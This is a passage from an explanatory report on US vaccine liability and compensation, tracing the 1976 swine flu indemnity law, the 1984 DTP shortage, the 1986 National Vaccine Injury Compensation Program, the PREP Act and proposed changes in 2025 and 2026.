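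The insurers feared the cost of handling claims more than large awards. Their policies required them to defend the makers in court even against baseless lawsuits, and nobody knew how many claims would follow 200 million vaccinations. In its *Memorandum for the President* (1976), HEW called these fears "ill-informed and exaggerated." It had tested the vaccine on 5,200 people and found few reactions. But a trial of that size would probably have missed a reaction that affected one person in 100,000.

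Members of the House health subcommittee had little sympathy for the companies. Henry Waxman asked whether the insurers were using the threat of a pandemic to "blackmail the American people" into paying higher rates. On July 1 the subcommittee shelved the indemnity bill and told HEW to settle the matter by contract. HEW then offered to pay the makers' losses and legal fees if the government failed to give proper warnings. The makers were willing to try this, but the insurers were not.

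Meanwhile, the makers kept producing the vaccine in bulk but would not bottle it or sign contracts to sell it. By mid-July they had 76 million doses in their freezers. Merrell told HEW that after July 20 it would buy no more of the eggs it used to make the vaccine. Under pressure from Congress, insurers tried to form a pool, as they had for nuclear plants. US companies agreed to cover the first layer of losses at a high price, but according to Neustadt and Fineberg, nobody in the US or abroad would cover losses above $12.5 million per maker. The insurers abandoned the effort on July 30.

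Congress was about to leave for a recess, and nobody had found a new case of swine flu anywhere for six months. Then, at the start of August, the press reported a deadly respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause. It wasn't, but by then a new liability bill was moving through Congress. Ford pressed House leaders to hold a vote without amendments, and on August 10 the House passed the bill by three to one before members had copies of it. Ford signed it two days later.

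### What the law gave the makers

U.S. Congress' *National Swine Flu Immunization Program of 1976* (1976) required anyone injured by the vaccine to bring claims against the United States instead of the maker, the distributor or the clinic. Victims could rely on any legal theory that would have worked against the maker in their state, including strict liability, and the law did not cap what they could recover. But they could not get a jury trial or punitive damages, because neither is available in tort claims against the federal government.

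After paying a victim, the government could sue a vaccine maker to recover the money and its legal costs if the maker had been negligent or had broken its contract. This right in theory left makers responsible for careless work, but the government also paid to protect them from that responsibility. Congress later refused to give the Department of Energy a similar right to sue its nuclear contractors.

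The makers arranged $230 million of cover against recovery suits. They set aside the first $10 million in their own fund and bought the remaining $220 million from insurers for a premium of $8.7 million. Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO 1979) found that the government paid for both the fund and the insurance as a cost of producing the vaccine.

| Cause of the injury | Who paid the victim | Who bore the cost in the end |
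|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable side effect | Government | Government |
| Maker's negligence, first $10 million | Government | Government, through the fund it had paid for |
| Maker's negligence, next $220 million | Government | Insurers, for a premium the government had paid |
| Maker's negligence, above $230 million | Government | The maker |

*Amounts are totals for all four makers.*

A careless maker therefore had little to fear from a recovery suit unless the harm was enormous. HEW's power as a buyer probably did more to encourage care. When Parke-Davis made at least two million doses from the wrong virus, HEW refused to pay for them, although the company suggested that the CDC might have supplied the wrong strain. The Food and Drug Administration also tested the vaccine before release. Ahart (1977) told Congress in *The Swine Flu Program* that almost 30% of the vaccine his auditors reviewed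 was too weak at first, and that the agency held it back until it met the minimum standard.

In return for the shield, the makers gave up any profit on the swine flu vaccine, though they could earn a reasonable profit on a second flu strain that some doses contained. They also had to help the government defend claims or lose their protection. The law added no new rules on how to make the vaccine. Its main safety provision required the government to write a consent form explaining the risks. Clinics and doctors got the same protection as the makers if they used the form and gave the shots for free.

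### The paralysis cases and the claims

Vaccinations began on October 1. Ahart told Congress that the first deliveries had slipped from July to October, mainly because of the liability dispute. In November a doctor in Minnesota reported that a vaccinated patient had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disorder that can cause paralysis and is sometimes fatal. By mid-December the CDC knew of 54 cases in ten states, and 30 of those patients had received the vaccine in the month before they fell ill. With still no sign of an epidemic, the government suspended the program on December 16, and the mass campaign never resumed. The program had given about 45 million shots, enough for roughly a fifth of the population.

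The CDC's advisers estimated that the vaccine caused one case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 to 200,000 shots. Epidemiologists who later reviewed the records attributed between 211 and 246 extensive cases to the vaccine. The CDC did not add a warning about the syndrome to its consent form until January 1977. Because the government had taken over the duty to warn, it had little basis for recovering the cost of claims from the makers, and by February 1979 it had not sued any of them for negligence. The government also agreed in the lawsuits that people who developed the syndrome after vaccination had to prove only that the vaccine had caused it.

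By December 1978, people had filed more than 3,300 swine flu vaccine claims against the government, compared with only 27 claims over other vaccines since 1963. The swine flu claims sought about $3.2 billion, and the government had paid 11 of them, for a total of $36,600. According to GAO, by October 1980 people had filed 3,965 claims and 1,384 lawsuits, and the government had paid $13.2 million. It had denied two-thirds of the claims and settled 316, for an average of about $39,000. Settled claims typically took well over a year and a half. The final bill must have been higher, because 1,157 lawsuits were still pending. A federal judge, Bartlett, was still ruling on one in 1986 (*Memorandum Order and Judgment*).

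The insurers were right that they couldn't price the risk. They feared a flood of baseless claims, but only about one vaccination in 11,000 led to a claim, and the unexpected cost came from a serious illness that the vaccine could cause. The insurers who covered the makers' negligence did well, and Ahart expected they might keep nearly the whole premium.

### Whether the makers would have refused to supply the vaccine

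The makers' threat was more credible than most because their insurers refused to cover them even at very high prices. The insurers wanted the government to defend the claims and may have been holding out for that, but the pool they proposed in July failed because they could not find enough companies willing to share the risk.

The makers also had little to gain by taking the risk themselves. The four companies spent about $39 million producing the vaccine, so even a generous profit would have been only a few million dollars each. By the end of 1978, claimants were seeking about 80 times the production cost. Most recovered far less than they sought, or nothing, but the makers could not have known that in 1976.

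However, the makers threatened to leave the program, not the vaccine business, and carried out only part of the threat. Three kept producing at full capacity, and by early August there were 125 million doses in bulk. Merrell later said it had stopped production only after meeting its initial quota. HEW expected the makers to sell their stock privately in the United States or abroad if the program collapsed, and thought they might be able to get some insurance for those sales.

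As the program's only buyer, the government would normally have had a strong bargaining position. But because it planned to vaccinate everyone, it needed even the smallest maker. HEW had legal authority to produce vaccine that was otherwise unavailable, and it included this among ten options it sent to Ford, but it could hardly have set up production for the whole country before winter.

A smaller program for people at high risk would have depended less on Merrell. HEW rejected this option because it would have reversed the promise to protect everyone, and because HEW doubted that the makers would release vaccine even for a limited program while people could still sue them. The program ended up using fewer than the 76 million doses already in freezers in July, but nobody could have been sure of that then.

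Congress therefore probably had to offer some protection to get the vaccine that autumn, but it may not have needed the vaccine that soon. In May, Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, had suggested stockpiling the doses until another outbreak appeared. That would have removed the deadline that gave the makers and insurers so much power, and since no epidemic came, it would also have prevented the paralysis cases. But vaccinating from a stockpile might have been too slow if the virus had spread quickly. When Ford asked in July whether anything had changed since March, his health officials told him that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown.

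### What Congress and the makers took from the episode

HEW did not want the law to become a precedent for smaller vaccine programs. In *Enrolled Bill S. 3735* (1976), the White House's file of advice to Ford on signing the bill, the budget office warned that it might become one anyway. Congress had described the procedure as necessary until it developed a permanent approach, and had ordered HEW to study alternatives, including a compensation system. HEW twice asked for more time, then sent Congress an analysis in November 1977 with no recommendation. Congress repealed the swine flu provisions in 1978 without creating a permanent system. A section heading in *Vaccines and Product Liability* describes Congress as ducking the issue in 1976.

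The makers had learned that the government would take over their liability if it wanted a vaccine badly enough, but they did not always demand this. In 1977 they supplied vaccine for federally funded childhood programs on condition that the states took over the duty to warn. In early 1978 they offered to fill states' flu vaccine orders on the same condition. These programs were much smaller, and the makers expected fewer people to sue. Their refusal in 1976 is therefore good evidence about a vast emergency campaign but weaker evidence about the ordinary vaccine market.

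The 1976 law had given victims a defendant that could always pay, but many still spent years in court. Rutkow, Maggy and colleagues (2007) write in *Balancing Consumer and Industry Interests in Public Health* that the episode was still a recent memory in 1986, when Congress responded to a shortage of childhood vaccines. This time Congress set up a no-fault program, hoping to let injured families avoid a courtroom fight.

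## Vaccine makers' departures and the 1986 deal

In 1984 two of the three companies that sold whooping cough vaccine across the United States stopped taking new orders, and health officials asked doctors to postpone booster shots. Vaccine makers could cite actual departures, whereas the nuclear firms of 1957 had only threatened to leave. But one of the two returned within a year without help from Congress, and firms had been giving up vaccines since the late 1960s, before lawsuits became a serious worry.

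### The whooping cough lawsuits

American children received the pertussis vaccine as part of DTP, a combined shot against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (whooping cough). The pertussis component often caused swelling and high fever, and sometimes seizures, without lasting harm. Parents who sued alleged that it had also caused permanent brain damage, and they had some scientific support at the time. Edmund Kitch, a law professor, wrote in *Vaccines and Product Liability* that a large English study suggested as many as one severe reaction for every 100,000 children vaccinated, or about 30 a year in the United States.

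According to a handout from North Dakota State University, later studies found no true link between DTP and permanent brain injury, and the supposed vaccine damage proved to be a form of infant epilepsy. Macbeth (2020), in *Response to Vaccine Immunity*, still writes that the vaccine left some children with diminished intellectual capacity, but cites law reviews for this, not medical studies. If the medical research is right, many suits blamed vaccine makers for illnesses that no amount of care could have prevented. Such liability raises a firm's costs without giving it a reason to be more careful.

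The pertussis vaccine could still have been made less likely to cause reactions. Robert Johnson, president of Lederle Laboratories by 1984, wrote in a 1978 memo that all US pertussis vaccines were considered more likely to cause reactions than a foreign competitor's, according to the Pink Sheet, a drug industry newsletter.

Counts of the lawsuits differ, but all rise steeply. NDSU gives one suit in 1978 and 73 in 1984, while Macbeth gives 24 in 1980 and an estimated 144 in 1985. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes a calculation that the DTP suits of 1984 sought $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales of the vaccine. NDSU puts the average claim that year at $46.5 million. Only 28 claims of that size would total $1.3 billion, so probably many of the 73 suits specified no amount.

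Makers had paid out very little by then. The National Research Council's *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985), a chapter of the report *Vaccine Supply and Innovation*, gives the results of a committee survey of four makers. In the ten years to spring 1984, the four had paid $2 million in settlements and about $1.8 million in legal costs for all their vaccines. But 166 suits were pending, about 65 more were filed over the next year, and some of the new settlements averaged $1 million.

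Two verdicts in 1984 worsened the outlook for vaccine makers. In April an Idaho jury awarded $1.1 million to a child who had developed a spinal cord disease after a DTP shot. The child's lawyers argued that Lederle could have sold a safer vaccine, like one that Eli Lilly had made until 1975. On June 1 a Kansas jury awarded $10 million, including $8 million in punitive damages, to a father who said he had caught polio from his child's oral vaccine, another Lederle product. Both juries had in effect rejected vaccines that federal health officials recommended. The Kansas Supreme Court did not overturn the second verdict until 1986.

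### Which firms left

On June 13, 1984, twelve days after the Kansas verdict, Wyeth announced that it would stop selling pertussis vaccine. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Availability* (1985), another chapter of the same report, describes what each company did.

| Maker of DTP vaccine | What it did | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | Stopped selling its vaccine in 1975 | A federal review questioned whether it worked |
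| Wyeth | Stopped selling in 1984 but made vaccine for Lederle to sell | Lawsuits and the cost of insurance |
| Connaught | Filled only existing contracts from mid-1984, then resumed sales in early 1985 | Could not get affordable insurance, then found some |
| Lederle | Stayed and raised its price | |
| Michigan and Massachusetts state laboratories | Stayed, mainly supplying their own states | |

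Lederle then had to supply most of the country, and some of its batches failed the company's own quality tests. In December the CDC's *Diphtheria-Tetanus-Pertussis Vaccine Shortage* warned that some areas might run out in January and that the shortage could last through most of 1985. The agency told doctors to postpone the fourth and fifth doses, normally given at 18 months and at four to six years, so that babies could still get their first three.

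The government had no DTP in reserve. It had started a vaccine stockpile in 1983 but spent the first year's money on vaccines with only one maker, which excluded DTP because it had three. When the CDC asked for offers of DTP in April 1984, only Connaught responded, and it withdrew in June. The committee estimated that an existing producer would need six to eight months to raise its output, and that a new plant would take two to four years. It also doubted that foreign makers would sell in the United States, given the lawsuits. As in 1976, Congress therefore had few other suppliers to turn to.

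Connaught's conduct is the best test of the threat. At a House hearing in December, its general manager, David Williams, said the company had kept producing at its normal pace and had about seven million doses in the pipeline. According to the Pink Sheet, he offered to release about three million within 60 days if the government would indemnify the company. He said a single adverse reaction could wipe out Connaught if it had no insurance. Connaught had been telling the truth about why it stopped selling DTP, but it did not need a liability shield to return. Congress did not provide the indemnity, and within a few months the company had found insurance and resumed sales.

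Wyeth's departure was more lasting. It sold its vaccine to Lederle at cost, giving up the profit but keeping the factory running, which suggests it wanted to avoid the lawsuits more than it wanted to stop making vaccine. Lederle stayed in the market even though it had lost both of the big verdicts.

### Other reasons to stop making vaccines

More than half of US vaccine producers had quit between 1968 and 1977, according to the National Academies' *Economic Aspects of Vaccine Innovation and Manufacturing*, the economics chapter of the 1985 report. Many of them therefore left before the 1974 court ruling that first alarmed the industry, or soon after it. The committee identified several other reasons for the decline:

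- The market was small. All US vaccine sales came to about $170 million in 1982, less than half the annual sales of one blood pressure drug, Inderal.
- Vaccines had little patent protection. Makers of 27 products held only two patents on the products themselves.
- Safety rules made companies spend heavily on testing years before they could sell anything.
- Governments bought 40% or more of the doses of some vaccines and had the power to hold prices down.

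The committee still thought liability mattered. Vaccines accounted for 5% to 15% of the surveyed companies' drug sales but about 40% of their liability claims. The companies would not disclose their profits, so the committee could not work out how much each cause had contributed.

Kitch, who served on the committee, argued more strongly that liability drove firms out. He thought the courts had made a firm's survival depend more on its willingness to gamble on lawsuits than on its skill in making vaccines. He disclosed that his father and brother were partners in the law firm defending Lederle's parent company in the Kansas case. His account of Eli Lilly also shows how hard it is to isolate one cause, since the company faced doubts about whether its vaccine worked, the expense of new trials and the threat of lawsuits all at once.

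*The National Childhood Vaccine Act*, an article on the 1986 law, points out that Congress assumed liability explained the departures. It argues that if this assumption was wrong, Congress should have left the courts alone, since their rules gave makers a reason to invest in safety. The number of makers did not recover after the law took effect. Six US companies held vaccine licenses in early 1984, and by 1991 only three manufacturers were selling vaccines in the country, according to The American Prospect (1991). Liability was probably the main reason for the DTP crisis of 1984, when two firms cited it within weeks of the verdicts, but it explains much less of the long decline in the number of makers.

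### Whether a higher price could have covered the lawsuits

DTP sold for about ten cents a dose until the early 1980s. Kitch calculated that nine million doses a year at that price brought in $900,000, less than the Idaho verdict. By late 1984 Lederle was charging $2.80. At the December hearing Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat who chaired the House health subcommittee, said the price had risen 2,000% in two years. He asked Johnson why a dose that cost 20 cents to make sold for 14 times as much. Johnson said that liability accounted for 30% to 40% of sales, or roughly $0.84 to $1.12 a dose. After manufacturing costs, that left at least $1.48 a dose for new equipment, research, other costs and profit.

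If the English study had been right and all 30 children injured each year had won as much as the child in Idaho, the awards would have totaled about $34 million a year, or $3.80 a dose. Lederle could have covered that by raising its price again. It did raise the price, and by the end of 1987 it was adding about $5.24 to each dose for liability.

Makers could therefore bear the average cost, but the uncertainty was a bigger problem. If juries had awarded $10 million each time, as in Kansas, the cost would have been more than $33 a dose. Juries might also have blamed the vaccine for illnesses it did not cause. One of the remaining makers estimated its potential liability at 200 times its yearly vaccine sales, according to a law article by Cheffers. A large company could set money aside and wait to see how the cases went, but a smaller one needed insurance.

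The 1985 committee's list of alternatives included leaving the courts alone and having the government accept higher prices for the vaccine it bought, according to the National Academies. This might have kept Lederle and Connaught in the market, but families would have paid more too. Manning (1996), an economist, estimated that by 1985 the change in liability had cut the number of children properly immunized against polio and the three DTP diseases by about one million. Manning treated the extra cost as insurance that parents had to buy with the vaccine, and found that it left them worse off. News about brain damage may also have deterred some parents, so it is hard to say how many were deterred by price alone.

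Manning's estimate supports a different argument for a shield, though it doesn't explain why firms left. A vaccinated child also protects other children, so when a high price prevents a vaccination, society loses more than the buyer does. Nuclear power had no comparable benefit that depended on a low price for each household.

### LYMErix, a vaccine without the shield

The later withdrawal of LYMErix, a vaccine against Lyme disease, is another case in which a maker lacked protection. LYMErix went on sale in the United States at the end of 1998. The 1986 program did not cover it, because the program applied only to vaccines that the CDC recommended for routine use in children, and regulators had approved LYMErix for people aged 15 to 70. Within a year of its release, patients were suing its maker, SmithKline Beecham, claiming that the vaccine caused arthritis. Federal regulators investigated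 the reports and did not find that it did. The company, by then GlaxoSmithKline, withdrew the vaccine in February 2002.

GlaxoSmithKline said it withdrew LYMErix because of poor sales, which had several explanations. People needed three doses over a year and might have needed boosters. The CDC's advisers had suggested only that people in high-risk areas consider the vaccine. The lawsuits also brought bad publicity, which a compensation program might have reduced but would not have eliminated. The case fits the idea that lawsuits can help drive a useful vaccine off the market, but it doesn't show that LYMErix would have survived with a liability shield.

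In 2017, however, GlaxoSmithKline introduced Shingrix, a shingles vaccine for older adults that the program also did not cover, and it became one of the company's best-selling products. A large and profitable market can evidently make up for the risk of lawsuits, though the DTP market, at ten cents a dose, could not.

### What each side wanted

The American Academy of Pediatrics and a group of parents drafted the first compensation bill, and Senator Paula Hawkins, a Florida Republican, introduced it in 1983. The parents wanted money for injured children without years in court, but they opposed any limit on their right to sue. The pediatricians worried mainly about vaccine supply. *National Childhood Vaccine Injury Compensation Act*, an account of their campaign, says they also hoped for cheaper vaccines and more predictable outcomes for injured families.

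Waxman introduced a House version in June 1984 that let families choose between the program and a lawsuit. The makers objected to that choice. In September, the Pink Sheet reported that Johnson wanted compensation to be the only remedy where nobody was at fault, and wanted only the government to be able to sue a negligent maker. Merck would have let families sue for negligence. Lederle, at least, objected less to paying victims than to not knowing how much it would have to pay. Johnson said that if costs became predictable, makers might be able to pay the compensation themselves through their prices, without a government fund.

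The Reagan administration agreed with vaccine makers that a compensation program would not relieve the pressure on them if families could still sue. In April 1985 a federal working group proposed banning punitive damages and capping awards for pain and distress at $100,000. This would have limited the makers' liability without setting up a compensation program. A revised Hawkins bill that year came closer to the makers' position by requiring families who applied for compensation to give up their lawsuits.

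By 1986 Waxman had a new bill, funded by a tax on each dose. Reagan's *Statement of Administration Policy* said the bill would create a costly entitlement without adequate evidence of need and would do little to secure the vaccine supply. It also rejected the tax and warned that the president's advisers would recommend a veto. In October Waxman removed the tax so the bill could bypass the House tax committee, the Pink Sheet reported. Congress passed the program on the last day of its session without funding it.

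The final law was a compromise that limited lawsuits against vaccine makers without imposing the ban Lederle had wanted. Families had to apply to the program first, but they could reject its decision and go to court. The law gave makers new protection in court against claims over unavoidable side effects, and they no longer had to warn parents directly if they had warned doctors. It also restricted punitive damages against makers that had followed federal rules.

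### Reagan's reservations and the 1987 tax

Congress had put the vaccine program in the same bill as a measure letting companies export drugs that US regulators had not yet approved. Reagan wanted the export measure, and drug makers strongly supported it, according to The Scientist's *New Law Allows Drug Export*. Supporters of the bill used the export measure to press him to sign. Senator Orrin Hatch argued that if Reagan vetoed the bill, Congress would probably pass something similar the next year, the Pink Sheet reported.

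Reagan signed the bill on November 14, 1986, "with mixed feelings." In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he accepted that unpredictable liability had caused many makers to abandon childhood vaccines, but complained that the program dealt only with compensation. This complaint understated the bill's new limits on lawsuits. He also objected that courts would run the program instead of the executive branch, and that similar victims could still receive very different awards. A major reason he signed was that the program could not start until Congress passed a separate law to fund it. He wanted that law to fix these problems and to take no money from the Treasury.

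He got only part of this. Education Week (1987) reported that Waxman was again seeking a tax on each dose, and on December 22, 1987, Reagan signed a budget law that included one. The Pink Sheet's *Vaccine compensation* gives the rates: $4.56 for DTP, $4.44 for the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, 29 cents for polio, and 6 cents for the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine without pertussis. Congress thus expected the pertussis component to account for nearly all the cost of DTP injuries. The tax paid only for injuries from vaccines given after the program took effect. Congress used general revenue for older injuries, despite Reagan's condition. The Pink Sheet's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Costs of $315 Mil* reported a July 1987 House estimate that those claims would cost up to $54 million in the first year.

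### What the makers gave in return

The makers accepted little new regulation in exchange for the shield. They already needed a federal license for each vaccine, and regulators could already hold back batches that failed to meet standards. The act added safety duties, but most fell on doctors and the government. It did not require any company to stay in the market, bring back a vaccine it had dropped or lower its prices.

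Makers collected the tax but could pass it on to buyers. In March 1988 Johnson told senators that Lederle would not lower its DTP price until lawsuits declined. According to the Pink Sheet, the company had halved its own liability charge to $2.62 a dose when the tax began, but the tax was larger than the cut. The deal therefore initially raised the vaccine's price by about 25%, which implies an increase from roughly $7.80 to $9.70.

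The Pink Sheet reported that new suits against DTP makers fell from 255 in 1986 to 50 in 1989. By 1990 Lederle was setting its price on the assumption that the program would cover nearly all claims, though an executive warned that the liability of the early 1980s could return if the program faltered. Congress had let the company decide how much of any saving to pass on to buyers.

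## How the vaccine compensation program pays claims

The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program opened in October 1988. By August 2026 it had found about half of its decided claims eligible for payment and had spent about $5.6 billion. Congress originally wanted a decision within a year, but claims now take two to three years on average.

### From petition to award

Suppose a woman develops Guillain-Barré syndrome, the nerve disorder linked to the 1976 swine flu shots, two weeks after an ordinary flu shot. She can't sue the manufacturer or the clinic for more than $1,000 until she has applied to the program. To apply, she must file a petition with the US Court of Federal Claims within three years of her first symptoms, and her illness must generally have lasted more than six months. The Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) is the opposing party, and the vaccine's maker takes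 no part in the case.

The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the HHS agency that runs the program, reviews the claimant's medical records (Congressional Research Service, *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters*, 2026). Justice Department lawyers then argue the government's side. A special master, a court officer who works much like a judge, decides the case without a jury. The law allows only eight special masters nationwide.

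The case depends heavily on the Vaccine Injury Table, a federal regulation that covers 16 types of vaccine. It lists 14 injuries and how soon after vaccination each must begin. For the seasonal flu vaccine, Guillain-Barré syndrome qualifies if it starts 3 to 42 days after the shot. The special master would therefore presume that the vaccine caused this woman's illness, and the government would have to prove that something else did.

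If her symptoms had started after ten weeks, she would have to prove that the vaccine more likely than not caused her illness. Under *Althen*, a 2005 appeals court decision, she would need a plausible medical theory linking the vaccine to the illness, a logical sequence of cause and effect in her own case, and symptoms that began when the theory predicts.

If she wins, the program pays for her past and future care and her lost earnings. It also pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, according to HRSA (2025). If the vaccine caused a death, the family receives $250,000. The total award has no limit, but special masters can't award punitive damages. Congress has never adjusted the two $250,000 figures for inflation, although prices have roughly tripled since 1986. The program also pays her lawyer, who can't take a share of her award. It pays the lawyer even if she loses, as long as she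 had a reasonable basis for her claim and filed it in good faith.

### Leaving the program to sue

If the woman accepts the decision, she gives up her right to sue the maker or the clinic. If she rejects it, she gets no award but can sue. However, the 1986 act bars claims over unavoidable side effects, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2011 that this bar covers design defect claims.

She can also withdraw if the special master hasn't decided her case within 240 days. Most cases take much longer, so almost anyone who wants to leave can, and the delays weaken the shield. Congress's auditors found in 2014 that petitioners rarely left this way, but the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026) reports that a growing number now do. In 2022 hundreds of people sued Merck over Gardasil, its HPV vaccine. One lawyer has withdrawn about 320 cases so his or her clients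 could sue. The chief special master refused to pay that lawyer's fees in one of them, finding that the medical records did not support the claim. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that people who miss the program's filing deadline can't sue the manufacturer either.

### The tax on each dose

The program pays claims from a federal tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. A measles, mumps and rubella shot is therefore taxed $2.25, down from $4.44 when the tax began. The original rates varied with risk, but the flat rate does not, so a maker whose vaccine injures more people pays no more per dose.

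Manufacturers can pass the tax on, so most of the cost probably falls on the health insurers and governments that buy vaccines. *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), by the health policy research group KFF, reports that the tax raised $131 million in fiscal year 2025, less than half of the $314 million the fund spent. The fund also received $169 million in interest on its investments and $63 million in refunds.

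The program can cover a vaccine only if Congress has passed a law taxing it. The CDC must also recommend the vaccine for routine use in children or pregnant women, and HHS must then add it to the table. COVID-19 vaccines remain outside the program partly because Congress has not taxed them.

### What the program has paid

The figures below come mainly from HRSA's *Data & Statistics* (2026). KFF gives the fund's balance, and the Congressional Research Service gives the number of pending petitions.

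| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Petitions filed by August 1, 2026 | 30,096 |
| Petitions found eligible for payment | 13,310 |
| Petitions dismissed | 13,360 |
| Paid to injured people and families | $5.02 billion |
| Paid for lawyers' fees and costs | $650 million |
| Petitions pending, September 30, 2025 | More than 3,400 |
| Balance of the fund, September 30, 2025 | $4.66 billion |

Congress designed the program for children, but adults now file most claims. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counted 1,869 petitions between June 2024 and November 2025, about 94% of which involved adults. The flu vaccine, which joined the program in 2005, accounts for three-quarters of the successful petitions filed from 2006 to 2024. Over that period, HRSA counted 11,050 paid petitions and 5.65 billion doses distributed, or nearly two paid petitions per million doses, though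 it rounds the rate to one.

### Why claims became a fight

The first version of the law gave special masters 365 days to decide a claim. By 1989 a House report had described delays, and Congress shortened the deadline to 240 days. Special masters did not have to decide whether anyone was at fault, but they still had to decide whether the vaccine caused the injury, which is often harder. Government lawyers could contest causation, and each side could bring medical experts.

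When HHS revised the table in 1995, it stopped presuming that the DTP vaccine had caused lasting seizure disorders, and it narrowed the definition of encephalopathy, a broad category of brain injury. Research on DTP and brain damage supported the revision, but many families who would once have qualified automatically now had to prove that the vaccine had caused the injury. Claims found eligible each year fell from 169 in 1997 to 52 in 2003. The revision can't explain all of this fall, because the program was also finishing its backlog of injuries from before 1988, and doctors were switching to a purified whooping cough vaccine.

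Fears that vaccines caused autism later led to a surge of petitions, with 2,592 in fiscal year 2003 alone. The special masters handled the autism claims together and found no causal link in the test cases they heard. In 2011 and 2012 the program dismissed more than 4,300 petitions, most of them about autism. The 2014 audit found that petitions filed since 1999 had taken five and a half years on average. Without the autism cases, the average was still three and a half years, so those cases explain only part of the delay.

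The program has since become more generous. It found 77% of the petitions it decided between 2016 and 2025 eligible for payment, compared with 28% in the previous decade, when the autism dismissals lowered the figure. In 2017 HHS added shoulder injuries, which are usually caused by poor injection technique, to the Vaccine Injury Table. About 60% of awards now come from settlements in which HHS does not accept that the vaccine caused the injury. Settling saves time, but eight special masters still have more than 400 pending cases each.

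Lawyers' fees and costs rose from about 4% of the program's payments in 2000 to 31% in 2025, mainly because awards became smaller, rather than because of more legal fighting. The average award fell from $926,000 to $138,000 as shoulder injuries replaced severe injuries to children. Legal costs per successful claim rose from about $30,000 to $44,000, which is less than inflation, but even a claim for a shoulder injury still takes tens of thousands of dollars of legal work.

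### The emergency shield and COVID-19

Congress passed a much stronger shield in 2005 for emergencies like the one it had feared in 1976. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act lets the HHS secretary declare an emergency and name the vaccines, drugs and devices needed for it. Their makers and the people who give them are then immune from almost all lawsuits. A separate fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, pays people with serious injuries.

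| | 1986 program | PREP Act fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Special masters, with appeals to higher courts | HHS staff, with no appeal to a court |
| Time to file | Three years from the first symptoms | One year from vaccination |
| Proof, if no table applies | More likely than not | "Compelling" medical and scientific evidence |
| Pain and suffering | Up to $250,000 | Nothing |
| Claimant's lawyer | Program pays | Claimant pays |
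| Lawsuits afterwards | Allowed, with limits | Only for willful misconduct |
| Source of money | Tax on each dose | Money Congress votes each year |
| Share of decided claims found eligible | 50% | 1.5%, for COVID-19 |

By June 1, 2026, people had filed 14,152 COVID-19 claims, about 11,000 of them over vaccines, according to HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026). HHS had decided 7,407 of the claims. It found 109 eligible and had paid 60. The other 6,745 were awaiting a decision.

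Most denials were unrelated to whether the product caused the injury. HHS rejected 2,944 claims because it had not received the medical records it asked for, and 2,633 because people had missed the one-year deadline. It rejected only 1,457 for lack of proof or because the person had no covered injury. Of the claims decided on medical grounds, about 7% succeeded. That is still far below the 1986 program's rate, but it suggests that a longer deadline and help from lawyers would make a large difference.

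About three-quarters of the fund's payments, including those for earlier emergencies, have been under $10,000, although one person with a COVID-19 vaccine injury received $5.9 million. The fund pays more for a death than the 1986 program does. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (thevaccinecourt, 2026) reports a recent death benefit of $370,376.

HHS has no table of presumed injuries for COVID-19 vaccines, so its staff must assess each claim individually. GAO reported that HRSA had planned to propose a table by November 2024, but Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table* describes HHS as still preparing to draft one in July 2026. PREP Act protection for the vaccines lasts through 2029, years after the public health emergency ended. Some lawyers and politicians want to move COVID-19 vaccine claims to the 1986 program, which would give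 victims better terms. But without more special masters, 11,000 new claims would roughly quadruple that program's backlog.

### Attempts to change the program in 2025 and 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime vaccine critic who became HHS secretary in 2025, wrote that year that the program "routinely dismisses meritorious cases outright or drags them out for years," according to Bloomberg Government's *RFK Jr.'s Vaccine Injury Program Push Clashes With Policy Moves*. He also wants to lengthen the three-year filing deadline because many people discover their injuries later. Sentinel Colorado reports that some health experts and lawyers agreed that the program needed to clear its backlog but feared that he would extend it to injuries that vaccines don't cause.

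The main concern is autism. Kennedy has suggested adding it to the table, or broadening the definitions of two brain conditions so that it would qualify, according to KFF Health News' *Inside the High-Stakes Battle Over Vaccine Injury Compensation*. In March 2026 his ally Aaron Siri, a lawyer for people who claim vaccine injuries, petitioned HHS to add more than 300 conditions and threatened to sue if it refused (Axios' *HHS pressed to expand vaccine injury table* (2026)). A group of claimants' lawyers argues that the 1986 act requires the secretary to add any injury "associated with" a vaccine. Under that reading, HHS might have to add illnesses that merely tend to appear at the age when children get their shots.

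Adding autism to the vaccine injury table could quickly exhaust the fund. Its $4.66 billion would pay for about 34,000 awards at the average for 2025, or about 5,000 at the average for 2000, when more claims involved severely injured children. More than 100,000 children born in the United States each year later receive an autism diagnosis. The act also lets people who become eligible through a change to the table claim for injuries that occurred up to eight years before the change.

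Before Kennedy can make such a change, HHS must give an outside advisory commission at least 90 days to review it and then take public comments for 180 days. Opponents can also challenge the result in court. But HHS fired half of the commission's members in January 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Stress-Testing Proposals to Add Autism to the VICP* (2026).

HHS has also created doubt about which vaccines the program covers. In January 2026 the CDC stopped recommending six vaccines for all children, including the flu vaccine. Siri argues that a vaccine without a routine recommendation falls outside the program. In Bloomberg Government's *New US Vaccine Guidance for Kids Raises Risk for Injury Program*, other vaccine lawyers reply that HHS would first have to amend the table through a formal rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *CDC’s Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule*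 (2026) adds that the act doesn't clearly let the secretary remove a vaccine. If he removed one, its maker would lose the shield but might still owe the tax, which only Congress can repeal. A federal court suspended the new schedule in March, and the government appealed in April. By May HHS had not changed the table to match the new schedule.

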